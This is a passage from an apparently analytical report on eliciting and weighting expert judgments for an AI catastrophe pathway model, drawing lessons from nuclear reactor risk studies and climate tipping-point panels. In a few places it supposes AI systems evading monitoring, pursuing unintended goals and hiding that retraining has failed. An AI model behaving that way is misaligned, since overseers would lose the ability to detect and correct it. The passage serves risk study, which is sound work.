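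Performance weighting helps little when every expert on the panel performs poorly. Cooke describes a study of eight experts who all scored badly. In 55 trials, he set the weights using only one or two seed questions, so an expert could get nearly all the weight by luck and then do badly on the other questions. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in only 21 of these trials.

The evidence on whether to rely on a single expert is conflicting. Lin and Cheng found that both performance-weighted and equal-weighted pools significantly outperformed the best expert on left-out questions. But in Cooke and colleagues' test, performance weighting beat equal weighting by the most in studies where the best expert received all the weight. The two tests used different collections of studies, and Lin and Cheng removed one question at a time, which especially penalizes a single expert whose rank depends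 on a few answers. It is safer to conclude that one very well-calibrated expert can be enough, but ten seed questions are seldom enough to tell whether a panel has one.

### Yes-or-no events

All of these tests used measurable quantities, such as the weight of fish in a lake. Event probabilities need many more seed questions, so Hanea and colleagues looked for substitutes that require none, and compared 21 ways of combining probabilities.

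Hanea and colleagues' richest data came from 25 people, mostly students and early-career researchers, who judged whether 25 social science findings would replicate. One method gave more weight to participants who did well on an optional quiz about statistics and research practice. Others gave more weight to those who gave narrow ranges, offered a greater variety of reasons, or were willing to change their answers after discussion. All the methods had average Brier scores between 0.11 and 0.15, where lower is better. On a second set of 155 geopolitical questions, the usable methods scored between 0.09 and 0.10. Most methods did slightly better than a simple average, but Hanea and colleagues consider the differences too small to support a firm ranking and doubt that the gains justify asking participants for the extra information.

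Selecting experts by performance has had one impressive success on yes-or-no questions, the Good Judgment Project, which Colson and Cooke cite. It won the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament after selecting a small group of superforecasters from more than 3,000 participants, in effect giving zero weight to 98% of them. The tournament asked hundreds of questions over four years, and most resolved within 12 months. Luck explains much less of a high score on that many questions than it would on a panel on AI catastrophe, which would have perhaps 10 or 20 resolved questions.

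### Whether the results transfer to AI

Cross-validation tests whether performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others, but the same analyst usually wrote both sets, about the same field and with similar deadlines. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that if experts' scores depend on something specific to the seeds, the advantage of performance weighting might not carry over to the target questions. Hemming and colleagues ask how much seeds can differ from targets before good scores stop being informative. No test has settled this, and an AI pathway requires extrapolating a long way, from benchmark scores next summer to P(F|C,M) in 2035.

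The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the nearest thing to a test in this field. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a four-stage process rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some had deadlines within a few years and others were about much later catastrophes, so the Institute can compare participants' accuracy on the short-term questions with their views on long-term risk.

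The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, but the domain experts did better on AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the results AI systems achieved on three benchmarks.

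| Benchmark | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

These two kinds of forecaster can also have very different views on catastrophe. In a separate study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned participants, all domain experts, gave a 20% probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The skeptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. For these broad groups, whether accuracy tracks views on AI risk depends on which questions are used to measure accuracy. The results on all 38 questions are no reason to prefer either group, but the results on the AI benchmark questions favor the domain experts.

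An analyst could turn the benchmark results into weights. Suppose domain experts put the risk at 20% and superforecasters put it at 0.12%, and their benchmark forecasts matched those in the table. Equal weighting gives a risk of about 10%. The domain experts' three benchmark probabilities multiply to 0.0233 and the superforecasters' to 0.00135, a ratio of about 17 to one. Weighting the groups in that proportion gives the domain experts 95% of the weight and raises the pooled risk to 19%.

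But all three benchmarks measure language models, and the scores probably rose for much the same reasons. If the analyst counts them as a single result, using the geometric mean of the three ratios, the evidence favors the domain experts by only 2.6 to one. Their weight falls to 72% and the pooled risk to 14%. Seed questions from the laboratory trial with novices could shift weight toward the superforecasters, who predicted its results better than virologists did.

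Even a fair test of benchmark forecasting would provide little evidence about the disagreement between the concerned and skeptical groups. An expert can correctly predict that AI capabilities will grow quickly but misjudge whether the systems will pursue unintended goals. In the C-M-F-H chain, benchmark seeds are evidence about who understands C, and the two groups could agree completely on C while differing a hundredfold on the rest of the chain.

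### Choosing between the rules

Performance weighting is the better choice when the target is a measurable quantity, the panel has at least ten fairly independent seed questions that closely resemble the target, and one or preferably two experts score well on them. A pathway study may have a few targets like this, such as how long a developer will take to withdraw a faulty model. The analyst should also cross-validate on the panel's own seed questions. Colson and Cooke suggest that if performance weighting beats equal weighting in-sample but does worse on held-out questions, that may be a reason to use equal weights for that study.

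Equal weighting is better when the targets are yes-or-no events without closely related seed questions, when the answers to the seed questions are likely to rise or fall together, or when nobody on the panel scores well. It is also better when a range that is too narrow would do more harm than one that is too wide. Most steps of an AI catastrophe pathway meet several of these conditions.

The non-optimized weights, which leave nobody out, are a compromise between the two. In Nane and Cooke's in-sample results for the 49 studies, these weights raised average calibration from 0.31 to 0.37 and informativeness from 0.60 to 0.86. The optimized version reached 0.50 and 1.26, but it also had more freedom to fit the seeds. A simpler compromise is to exclude only experts with extremely poor scores and weight the others equally. The reshuffling test suggests that some experts really are very poor judges,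 but none of the held-out tests included this rule.

Weighting the whole chains from Ines, Jonas and Petra equally produced an estimated catastrophe risk of 3.8%, while giving Jonas all the weight produced 0.48%. His excellent score on ten seed questions is a good reason to trust his ranges for similar quantities, but it is not enough to justify cutting the risk estimate by a factor of eight.

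## What nuclear and other risk assessments show about accuracy

The tests of performance weighting scored experts on single quantities, but a pathway model multiplies many judgments together. Probabilistic risk assessment, mainly of nuclear reactors, has the longest record of doing this. Its practitioners have compared some of their inputs with operating data, and several reactor cores have melted since the first big study came out in 1975.

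### The error bands of the Reactor Safety Study

Rasmussen's team needed failure rates for many valves, pumps and switches, and for the people who operate them. The team used records where they existed. Elsewhere it relied on simplified models, engineering opinion and, "in the last resort, subjective judgments", according to Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The team entered each rate as a distribution, with a range around its median, and used these ranges to calculate an error band for its final estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years.

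The NRC had commissioned the review in 1977, after critics attacked the study, and chose the physicist Harold Lewis to lead it. His group wanted the NRC to use event trees and fault trees more. It couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was certain that the error bands were too narrow. It blamed thin data, bad statistics and the lack of a good way to quantify failures with a common cause. Lewis later said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty.

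An analyst who multiplies the probabilities of several steps can easily get an error band that is too narrow by treating the errors as independent. Suppose there are four steps, and the 95th percentile for each is three times its median. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, they partly cancel, and the 95th percentile for the product is 3^√4 = 9 times its median. If one group of experts is equally optimistic about all four steps, the errors don't cancel, and the 95th percentile is 3⁴ = 81 times the median. Judgments by the same people are probably closer to the second case.

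The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body, had also reviewed the study. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argues that the study's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12, and its error bars too small by a factor of 13. EPRI and the Lewis Committee disagreed about whether anyone could tell which way the estimate was wrong, but both thought it was far less certain than it looked.

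The Lewis group criticized the "soothing tones" of the Reactor Safety Study's executive summary, according to the NRC's short history of the project, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). The Commission accepted the criticism and told its staff to be careful with the method. Several later assessments widened the study's distributions for component failure rates, partly to compensate for bias in the experts' estimates (Martz 1984, *On Broadening Failure Rate Distributions in PRA Uncertainty Analyses*).

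### How the component estimates held up

The broadest check on the study's inputs used reports of operating problems at American plants from 1969 to 1979. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, calculated how often accidents had begun and how often safety functions had failed. Many of their figures were within a factor of 10 of the study's medians.

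They call this reasonable agreement, which it is for rare failures. But the test used a fixed factor of 10 instead of the study's own ranges, so it doesn't show how often those ranges contained the observed rate. Errors of that size would also compound in a chain of conditional probabilities.

Winkler, Hora and Baca (1992), in *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques*, report that experts' estimates of average maintenance time were within a factor of four of plant records in 11 of 12 cases. Nine of the 12 estimates were too high. But the experts consistently underestimated how much the averages varied between plants and components. In an older study, engineers considerably underestimated how long it takes to repair generators, so experts don't always err on the side of caution.

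The same review collects studies that compared experts' ranges with known answers.

| Experts and quantities | Expected share of true values outside the range | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters, high and low temperatures | 25% | 21% |
| Weather forecasters, average temperature and rainfall up to five days ahead | 2% | 30% |
| Ten space scientists, reliability of space systems | 10% | 44% |
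| Eleven atmospheric scientists, dispersion experiments | 10% | 37% |

The first two rows show that experience as a weather forecaster does not guarantee good calibration. Forecasters in Chicago were almost perfectly calibrated over 17,514 forecasts of rain, which they made every day and could soon check against the weather. In the second row, forecasters assigned probabilities to intervals the researcher had fixed in advance, and they did about as badly as laypeople answering almanac questions.

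Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, explains that people develop reliable intuition only if they see many problems of the same kind, learn the right answers, and have evidence that bears on those answers. An engineer may meet these conditions for pump repairs, but no engineer meets them for a claim that a computer system fails less than once in a billion hours. Strigini finds it more reasonable to believe an expert who predicts that a system will miss such a standard, because that expert may well have seen similar projects fail.

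### Three later ways to run a panel

The NRC's next big study, NUREG-1150 (1990), reassessed severe accidents at five plants and used a dedicated procedure for expert judgment. The organizers gave panels of specialists training in probability and large numbers of reports. The specialists heard the questions at a first meeting and had about eight weeks to study them. They split hard questions into smaller ones and presented their analyses at a second meeting. The analysts then combined the answers, giving each expert equal weight.

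The study's organizers also let someone with a conflict of interest testify but not vote. This person worked for a pump manufacturer and knew things about the pump's performance under severe stress that the panel did not. The panel decided how much of the testimony to believe. A panel on AI catastrophe could likewise hear from staff of AI companies without counting their estimates.

All this made the judgments better informed and easier to trace, but it couldn't show that they were accurate, because most of the questions concerned accidents that had never happened. A European exercise from the same period gives some idea of how much such results depend on the analyst. Eight teams estimated the failure probability of one reactor's auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies cooling water when the main supply stops.

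| What the teams shared | Highest estimate divided by lowest |
|---|---|
| Nothing, at the first evaluation | 25 |
| A discussion of each other's qualitative analyses | 36 |
| The same fault tree | 9 |
| The same fault tree and the same data | About 1 |

Discussion alone did not bring the teams' estimates into agreement. Sharing a fault tree reduced the spread by a factor of four, and sharing data removed the remaining factor of nine. Winkler and colleagues point out that the final agreement doesn't mean the answer was right.

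In the 1990s the NRC and the European Commission jointly studied what happens after a reactor releases radioactive material. Both used computer codes to calculate the consequences. Goossens and Cooke, in *Expert judgement elicitation on probabilistic accident consequence codes*, note that the codes' developers had mostly supplied the earlier uncertainty distributions. For the joint study, the NRC and the Commission instead questioned specialists in the underlying science, and included seed questions to score them. Seed questions were possible because researchers can release a tracer and measure where it goes without an accident.

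In two panels that Cooke ran shortly before, such scores differed sharply between neighboring subjects. All 11 experts failed a calibration test on 36 questions about atmospheric dispersion (how a plume spreads), while three of the four experts were well calibrated on 24 questions about deposition (how material settles out of the air). The dispersion experts had received very little training, and the test was too harsh on them because answers about the same plume are not independent. Even so, an analyst who had scored only the deposition panel would have had no warning that the dispersion panel would do badly. The same could happen with an AI panel that is scored on C and then trusted on F.

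In the 1980s, two large studies of the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States reached very different results from much the same data. American nuclear organizations set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find out why. Robert Budnitz, who had served in the Lewis group, chaired the committee. Its 1997 report attributed much of the difference to the studies' procedures.

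In a SSHAC study, specialists argue for their own models as proponents, while evaluators have to weigh every model on its merits, including their own. The result is supposed to represent the range of views that informed specialists would hold if they had all seen the same evidence. Giving someone zero weight for a poor score on ten questions would not serve that aim. The questions would also be hard to write, because large earthquakes near any one site are so rare.

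The argument is partly persuasive for AI, where the serious disagreements are between schools of thought, and a few seed questions can't show which school is right. But SSHAC provides no way to detect whether the informed community as a whole is overconfident, as the dispersion experts were. An analyst can use SSHAC's debate between proponents and evaluators and also score the panel to find out whether its ranges are too narrow.

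### Predicted and actual accidents

When Lewis's group reported in September 1978, large American plants had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. At 95% confidence, that record rules out only rates above about 3/300, or one in 100 per reactor-year. The study's estimate was 200 times lower, and only its calculations supported a rate below one in 100. Frank von Hippel, a member of the group, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the true rate was well below the limit set by operating experience.

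Six months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its feedwater, a relief valve stuck open, and much of the core melted. By then, American plants had operated for roughly 400 reactor-years. If the true rate was one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that period was 2%. The accident therefore suggests the study's figure was too low, though it could have been bad luck.

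The study seems to have been better at ranking dangers. It identified small coolant leaks, human error and "transients" (disturbances such as a loss of feedwater) as important contributors to the risk, and all three later played a part in the accident at Three Mile Island. Lewis's group had already complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect their importance.

The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so the study's figure implies about one accident. There have been three, counting Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011) once each. The table shows how well different rates fit that record, assuming accidents are independent.

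| True rate per reactor-year | Expected accidents | Chance of three or fewer | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 10 | 1% | 99.7% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 4 | 43% | 76% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 98% | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | Over 99.9% | 0.1% |

Half a century of reactor operation is enough to reject the first and last rates. The record fits one in 5,000 better than one in 20,000 but can't exclude either. The American record alone is weaker evidence, because one accident in about 5,000 reactor-years is compatible with any rate from about one in 900 to one in 200,000.

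Even this comparison overstates the quality of the data. Rasmussen's team analyzed American designs, and Chernobyl's design was quite different. Operators also changed their plants after each accident, so the true rate did not stay constant. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents raises the total from three to five. At a rate of one in 20,000, the chance of five or more is 0.4%, compared with 8% for three or more. But one tsunami disabled all three Fukushima reactors, so their meltdowns were not independent, and counting them separately overstates the evidence against the study.

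Data from 20,000 reactor-years can't resolve a fourfold disagreement about nuclear risk, so the single outcome of an AI pathway in 2035 won't resolve a disagreement of that size either.

### Testing the steps with near misses

Engineers can test risk assessments better by studying accident precursors than by waiting for accidents. A precursor is an event that forms part of a sequence leading to core damage, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system that was not needed at the time. Lewis and colleagues recommended that the NRC analyze these partial accident sequences as they occurred, and the agency started a program to do so in 1979. For each precursor, analysts calculate the probability that core damage would have followed.

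Suppose a backup cooling system is out of order for 1% of a year, and the main system stops twice a year on average. The expected number of stoppages during the outage is 0.02. If the remaining safeguards fail 1% of the time, the precursor has a conditional probability of core damage of 0.02 × 0.01, or one in 5,000. When the main system actually stops, the analysts take that event as given and multiply the probabilities that each safeguard fails.

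Minarick and Kukielka searched about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, reviewed 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors. From these they estimated that severe core damage had occurred 1.7 to 4.5 times per 1,000 reactor-years, which is 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's rate for core melts. Three events dominated the estimate, and Three Mile Island alone contributed about half of it. The director of the center that did the work thought the result could be too low by a factor of two or three, or too high by one or two orders of magnitude. An overestimate of two orders of magnitude would account for the whole disagreement with the study.

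The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was much lower, at 1.6 per 10,000. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, attributes the drop to more reliable systems, extra protective features and weaker links between failures. Cottrell and colleagues (1984), in *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, could not show that all the falls in failure rates were statistically significant. The program later changed its models and its rules for selecting events so often that Sattison warns against reading its reports as a record of the overall trend.

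The individual steps are more useful than these totals for testing elicited probabilities. The program estimates the chance that a safety function fails on demand by dividing the observed failures by the number of times that tests or real events required it to work. If experts had put that chance at one in 1,000, the expected number of failures in 2,000 demands would be two. If they were right, the chance of six or more would be under 2%. Six recorded failures would therefore be fairly good evidence that this conditional probability was too low, even if no accident had occurred.

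Something similar should be possible for the middle of the C-M-F-H chain. Each time a developer catches a system evading its monitoring and tries to retrain it, the attempt is a small test of F. A tally of these attempts would show whether the experts who put P(F|C,M) at 0.10 or those who put it at 0.60 were closer for the systems in use at the time. It would be weaker evidence about 2035, since later systems may be better at hiding that retraining has failed. The tally would also leave out every case that nobody noticed.

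A tally also needs honest reporting. The law requires American nuclear plants to report failures of safety functions, resident inspectors can see what happens on site, and penalties are severe. Sattison describes compliance as virtually absolute. Without comparable rules, AI companies would decide which attempts to count and could easily leave out embarrassing failures.

### What the trees left out

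A risk estimate can be wrong because an expert gave a bad number, because the model treats linked failures as independent, or because the model omits the sequence of events that actually occurs. Seed questions help only with bad numbers from experts.

The Reactor Safety Study concluded that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed almost nothing to the total risk, but Lewis's group was unconvinced. Three events dominated the estimate that Minarick and Kukielka made from operating reports, and one of them was a 1975 fire that burned through a room full of electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Such a fire is also a shared cause of failure, because cables for different safety systems can run through the same room.

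Fukushima also involved both problems. Flooding disabled the backup power for several reactors at once. As in the hard alignment example, assuming independence would have made a risk calculation badly wrong, even with an accurate failure rate for each generator.

Omissions can also make an estimate too high. At Browns Ferry, the operators improvised and kept the core cool. The Reactor Safety Study gave almost no credit for that kind of adaptability, and Lewis's group considered this a major source of excess caution. An AI pathway may likewise leave out ways people would respond to a visible failure. This is one reason nobody can correct for omissions by multiplying the estimate by some number.

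Experts are not especially good at noticing what a risk model lacks. According to Strigini, they find flaws by recognizing patterns they have met before, so they can miss an unfamiliar omission. Some omissions are optimistic assumptions. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, a critique by a campaign group, objects that the studies assume plants meet safety requirements, although plants report more than a thousand violations a year. The equivalent in AI would be a risk model that assumes every company follows its published safety policy.

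Lewis and colleagues point out that no tree can be complete in the mathematical sense, so the practical aim is to show that only small contributions are missing. Precursor reports offer a rough check on completeness. In 1990, the NRC's program analyzed 28 precursors and set aside 53 other events as potentially significant but impractical to analyze. An AI modeler could similarly count the serious incidents that fit no branch of the tree. If there are many, the tree needs more work before anyone asks a panel for better estimates.

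### What carries over to AI

AI experts probably give ranges that are too narrow, since engineers, space scientists and weather forecasters do. They get less feedback than most of these groups, so their ranges are probably worse. Recording precursors and looking for shared causes make sense in any field.

The fairly good accuracy of component estimates should not carry over to AI, because those estimates came from people who had seen the same kinds of valves and pumps fail for years. The rest of PRA's success depends on similar familiarity. As Jackson and colleagues note, the method assumes that analysts can identify in advance most of the ways a system can fail, which they can't do for a general-purpose AI system.

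Touzet and colleagues compared five sectors, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that each combines probabilistic estimates with fixed requirements for unacceptable events. A reactor, for example, must have certain protections whatever its calculated risk. AI developers would find it harder to guarantee that unacceptable events won't happen, because they can't yet prove that a model will never behave in a given way.

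Lewis's group accepted subjective probabilities from people with a lot of relevant experience, such as racetrack handicappers. Where neither data nor such experience exists, it advised analysts to use the trees to work out how accidents could unfold, give bounds if they can, and otherwise state the limits of what they know. By that standard, the panel may be justified in giving a probability for C, but for H it should give at most a bound, wide enough that the panel would be surprised if the true value fell outside it.

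## What climate studies show about accuracy

Climate scientists have been asking experts about unprecedented events since the 1990s. Many of their questions resemble steps in a pathway, such as how likely the Greenland ice sheet is to melt if the world warms by a given amount. Analysts can compare the answers with observations or with later models and assessments, or they can score the same experts on seed questions. None of the target probabilities in the studies below has passed a test against observations, mostly because the target dates are still decades away. Some agree with later models or assessments. Certain ice sheet experts have given good ranges on seed questions, but those questions did not involve conditional probabilities.

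### Climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air. Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 American climate scientists about it for *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts* (1995). Nearly all of them centered their distributions somewhere between 2 and 4 °C, but one gave a narrow range well below 1 °C. That answer now looks untenable, because the world has already warmed by more than 1 °C with carbon dioxide only about 50% above its preindustrial level.

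In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gave a best estimate of 3 °C and a "likely" range of 2.5 to 4 °C. The other 15 experts therefore look accurate, but they all knew that a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C had been standard since 1979. Their agreement with the IPCC mainly shows that they reported what their field believed. Millner, Calel and colleagues call elicitations "important barometers of scientific knowledge" in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists’ uncertainty about climate change?* (2012).

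A later panel disagreed more with the IPCC. In *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories* (Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues, 2010), ten of 14 experts gave a probability above 0.17 that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C. The IPCC's 2021 ranges imply a probability between about 0.05 and 0.17. But the IPCC's figure is also a judgment, and even knowing the true sensitivity would barely help us judge which forecast was better, because it is only one outcome.

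Zickfeld and colleagues also asked experts how much the world would warm between 2000 and 2050 if greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate followed a specified course. Even for a moderate course, the experts' medians ran from 0.8 to 1.8 °C, and some of their middle 50% ranges did not overlap. Observations in 2050 can test these answers only if the real course resembles the specified one.

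Most of the experts expected 20 years of research to reduce their uncertainty only modestly. They may have been too pessimistic, since the IPCC's likely range shrank from 2.5 °C wide in 2007 to 1.5 °C wide in 2021.

### Tipping points as steps in a pathway

In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (2009), Kriegler, Hall and colleagues asked questions much closer to those in an AI pathway. Between October 2005 and April 2006, 52 scientists completed a questionnaire about large changes in the climate system. Each main question gave a range of temperature paths to 2200 and asked for the probability that warming would trigger a particular event.

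"Trigger" covers both starting a change and making it inevitable, because an ice sheet can take many centuries to melt. This definition suits policy but fails the outsider test, since Greenland could pass the point of no return long before anybody could tell. The definition of M in the running example has a similar weakness if it depends on a system's hidden goals.

Other parts of the definitions were more precise. Amazon dieback meant that at least half of the rainforest's current area turned into another kind of vegetation. Because logging and farming could also cause this, the experts had to assume that people would clear no more than 20% of the forest. Even so, the organizers had to change the definition of the El Niño event during the final phase of the study.

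Participants chose which events to answer questions about and could decline to give probabilities. They declined in 21% of responses, and nine of the 52 participants gave no probabilities. The other 43 gave a lower and an upper probability for each event instead of a single one, which suits a subject with so little data. The temperatures in the table are increases from 2000 levels.

| Event | Experts giving probabilities | Most experts' ranges at 2–4 °C | Most experts' ranges above 4 °C |
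|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet melts | 13 | Start at 10% or more | Start at 50% or more |
| Amazon rainforest dies back | 10 | Start at 10% or more | Start at 50% or more |
| West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrates | 14 | Reach above 10% | Start at 10% or more |
| Atlantic overturning circulation shuts down | 16 | Reach above 10% | Start at 10% or more |
| El Niño conditions become more persistent | 10 | Reach above 10% | Start at 10% or more |

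The ranges were very wide, with a third covering at least half the scale from 0 to 1, and the experts also disagreed with each other. *The odds of tipping*, a summary by the Potsdam institute (PIK) where Kriegler worked, suggests that news of accelerating glaciers may have prompted some of the higher estimates for West Antarctica. But all except one expert gave probabilities that never fell as the assumed warming rose, so they were at least paying attention to the condition.

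### Combining ranges without choosing weights

Kriegler and colleagues had no seed questions. They asked participants to rate their own expertise on each event and pooled only the answers of "core" experts, broadly those who answered on the subject where they rated themselves highest. They averaged the lower and upper probabilities separately. They doubted that equal weights properly express ignorance about who is the better expert, so they also varied each person's weight by up to 50% or 100% in either direction and recorded the widest resulting range.

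Suppose four experts give ranges for P(F|C,M) of 0 to 0.2, 0.1 to 0.4, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.8. If each expert's weight can vary by 50% from an equal share of 25%, it lies between 12.5% and 37.5%. The lowest possible average gives 37.5% to each of the two experts with the lowest lower bounds and 12.5% to each of the others, which comes to 0.375 × (0 + 0.1) + 0.125 × (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.125.

| Allowed weight for each expert | Pooled range |
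|---|---|
| 25% | 0.20 to 0.50 |
| 12.5% to 37.5% | 0.125 to 0.60 |
| 0% to 50% | 0.05 to 0.70 |

This method shows how much the answer depends on which experts the analyst trusts, without requiring the analyst to choose among them. It does not correct an error that the whole panel shares. The pooled lower limit is not a minimum that every expert accepts, since the first expert in the example thinks the probability could be zero.

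Kriegler and colleagues used the pooled answers to derive lower bounds on the probability that warming triggers at least one of the five events. The bounds, which they call conservative, were 0.16 for warming of 2 to 4 °C and 0.56 for more than 4 °C. They focused on lower bounds partly because asking people about an event may raise the probability they give it. They also acknowledge that scientists who were more worried about tipping points may have been more likely to take part.

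The probability that at least one of several events occurs depends heavily on how the events are related. If five independent events each have a probability of 0.15, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.85⁵, or 0.56. If the five always occur together, it is 0.15. A shared cause therefore reduces the chance that at least one of several catastrophes happens, but raises the chance that every step of a single pathway happens.

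### How one tipping event affects another

In the last part of the questionnaire, the experts judged how one tipping event would change the probability of another. They said melting of Greenland's ice would make a shutdown of the Atlantic circulation more likely, because fresh water from the ice weakens the circulation. A shutdown, in their judgment, would make Greenland's ice less likely to melt, because it would cool the region.

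Both judgments can be correct, but they can't both be conditional probabilities of the kind that the chain rule uses. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(B|A)/P(B) = P(A|B)/P(A)

so if learning of A makes B 50% more likely, learning of B must make A 50% more likely. Suppose Greenland's melting has probability 0.4, an Atlantic shutdown has probability 0.2, and the probability of a shutdown given melting is 0.3. The probability of melting given a shutdown is then 0.3 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.6, which is higher than 0.4. The experts' answers make sense as judgments about what one event would do to the other if it came first. An analyst who asks how one AI failure affects another should therefore specify which comes first.

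Later research supports the panel's general concern more than its numbers. *Remotely sensing potential climate change tipping points across scales* (2024) notes that successive IPCC reports raised the likelihood of such events. It adds that interactions between them increase the overall risk, although some interactions may reduce it. However, the IPCC's 2021 report expressed medium confidence that the Atlantic circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. Kriegler and colleagues describe an earlier panel of 12 scientists, in which those who thought a shutdown by 2100 was possible gave it probabilities from 0 to 0.6 for warming of 2 to 4 °C.

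Modelers now calculate tipping risks as well. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* (2024) simulates four of the five events, leaving out El Niño, with 11,000 combinations of thresholds, timescales and interaction strengths. The risk is the percentage of runs in which at least one event occurs, and it depends on the ranges the modelers choose for those inputs. If they take the interaction strengths from expert judgment, agreement between the calculated risks and the experts' estimates would be partly circular.

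### The first scored ice-sheet panel

In *An expert judgment assessment of future sea level rise from the ice sheets* (2013), Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall used Cooke's Classical Model to weight glaciologists by their answers to seed questions. One seed question was how much mass Iceland's nine main ice caps had gained or lost in 2009–2010. For warming of about 3.5 °C, the weighted panel's median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise between 2010 and 2100 was 29 cm, with a 90% range of 10 to 84 cm.

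In a follow-up on 3 °C of warming, weighting all nine experts equally gave an average rise of about 62 cm, while performance weighting, which gave weight to only two experts, produced 34 cm.

In 2015 Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal criticized how the 2013 study combined the experts' answers. They said the weighting relied on experts' ratings of their own expertise, and they proposed a "consensus" distribution instead. For each percentile, they sorted the experts' answers from lowest to highest and fitted a curve through them.

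Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”* that the weights did not depend on the self-ratings collected in the questionnaire. They argued that the consensus method was just an unusual way of averaging percentiles, a method that had failed a calibration test in 18 of 33 panels.

The reply settles the factual point about self-ratings, but its argument that the two methods are equivalent is weaker. It treats the fitted curve as a single number, but a curve through ranked answers would normally rise from the lowest answer to the highest. If the critics used the middle of that curve, the result would be close to an average of percentiles, and the poor record of such averages would count against them. That record covers many subjects, however, and neither side had observations of the ice sheets in 2100 to test its method against.

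### Scores and weights in the second panel

A larger study followed in 2018. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) describes two-day workshops in Washington and near London with 22 experts. The experts gave the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the contributions to sea-level rise from snow accumulation, surface runoff and discharge into the sea for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. They gave estimates for warming of 2 °C and 5 °C and for four dates from 2050 to 2300.

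Some experts misunderstood even these physical quantities. The analysts removed two of the 22 experts for misreading definitions or baseline values. During the second workshop, they also discovered that "discharge" was ambiguous. Four of the 22 had counted all the ice that leaves an ice sheet, although ice that already displaces seawater does not raise sea level when it floats away. One of the four had a large weight, so the analysts had to correct that expert's answers.

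The 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. According to Bamber and colleagues' supplement, eight had calibration scores above 0.01 and received weights.

| Expert | Calibration score | Informativeness on seeds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.40 | 1.32 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 28% |
| 8 | 0.15 | 1.28 | 11% |
| 12 | 0.09 | 1.68 | 9% |
| 27 | 0.09 | 1.51 | 8% |
| 9 | 0.09 | 1.41 | 7% |
| 24 | 0.04 | 1.96 | 4% |
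| 6 | 0.03 | 1.68 | 3% |
| The other 12 | 0.00000001 to 0.004 | 1.45 to 2.44 | 0% |

The optimal cutoff would have kept only experts 3 and 14, both from the American workshop. Bamber and colleagues instead chose a cutoff of 0.01 so that both workshops would be represented. This barely lowered the combined score on the seed questions, which was 0.48 with eight experts and 0.49 with two.

Choosing 0.01 also made the pool more stable. Removing any one seed left the eight-expert pool's calibration score between 0.29 and 0.66, compared with 0.63 on the full set. The optimized weights were much less stable when Cooke and colleagues left out three seeds at a time.

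An equal-weight pool of all 20 experts had a calibration score of 0.13 and about half the informativeness of the optimized pool. These comparisons are in-sample and have the same bias as those in the pooled database of seed-question studies.

### What the weights did to the projections

The published results use the eight weighted experts and add the ice loss that would occur if the 2000–2010 rate continued. For warming of 5 °C, the median contribution from the ice sheets by 2100 is 51 cm, with a 90% range of 7 to 178 cm. For 2 °C, the median is 26 cm and the range is 3 to 81 cm.

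The study's main equal-weight comparison includes only the eight experts who passed the cutoff, and weighting them equally changes the result little. Including the other 12 changes it much more. The supplement's projections for all 20 experts assume that the ice processes are independent, while those for the eight do not. The means are still comparable because the mean of a sum doesn't depend on how its parts are related. The figures below exclude the added ice loss, which would raise each by about 8 cm.

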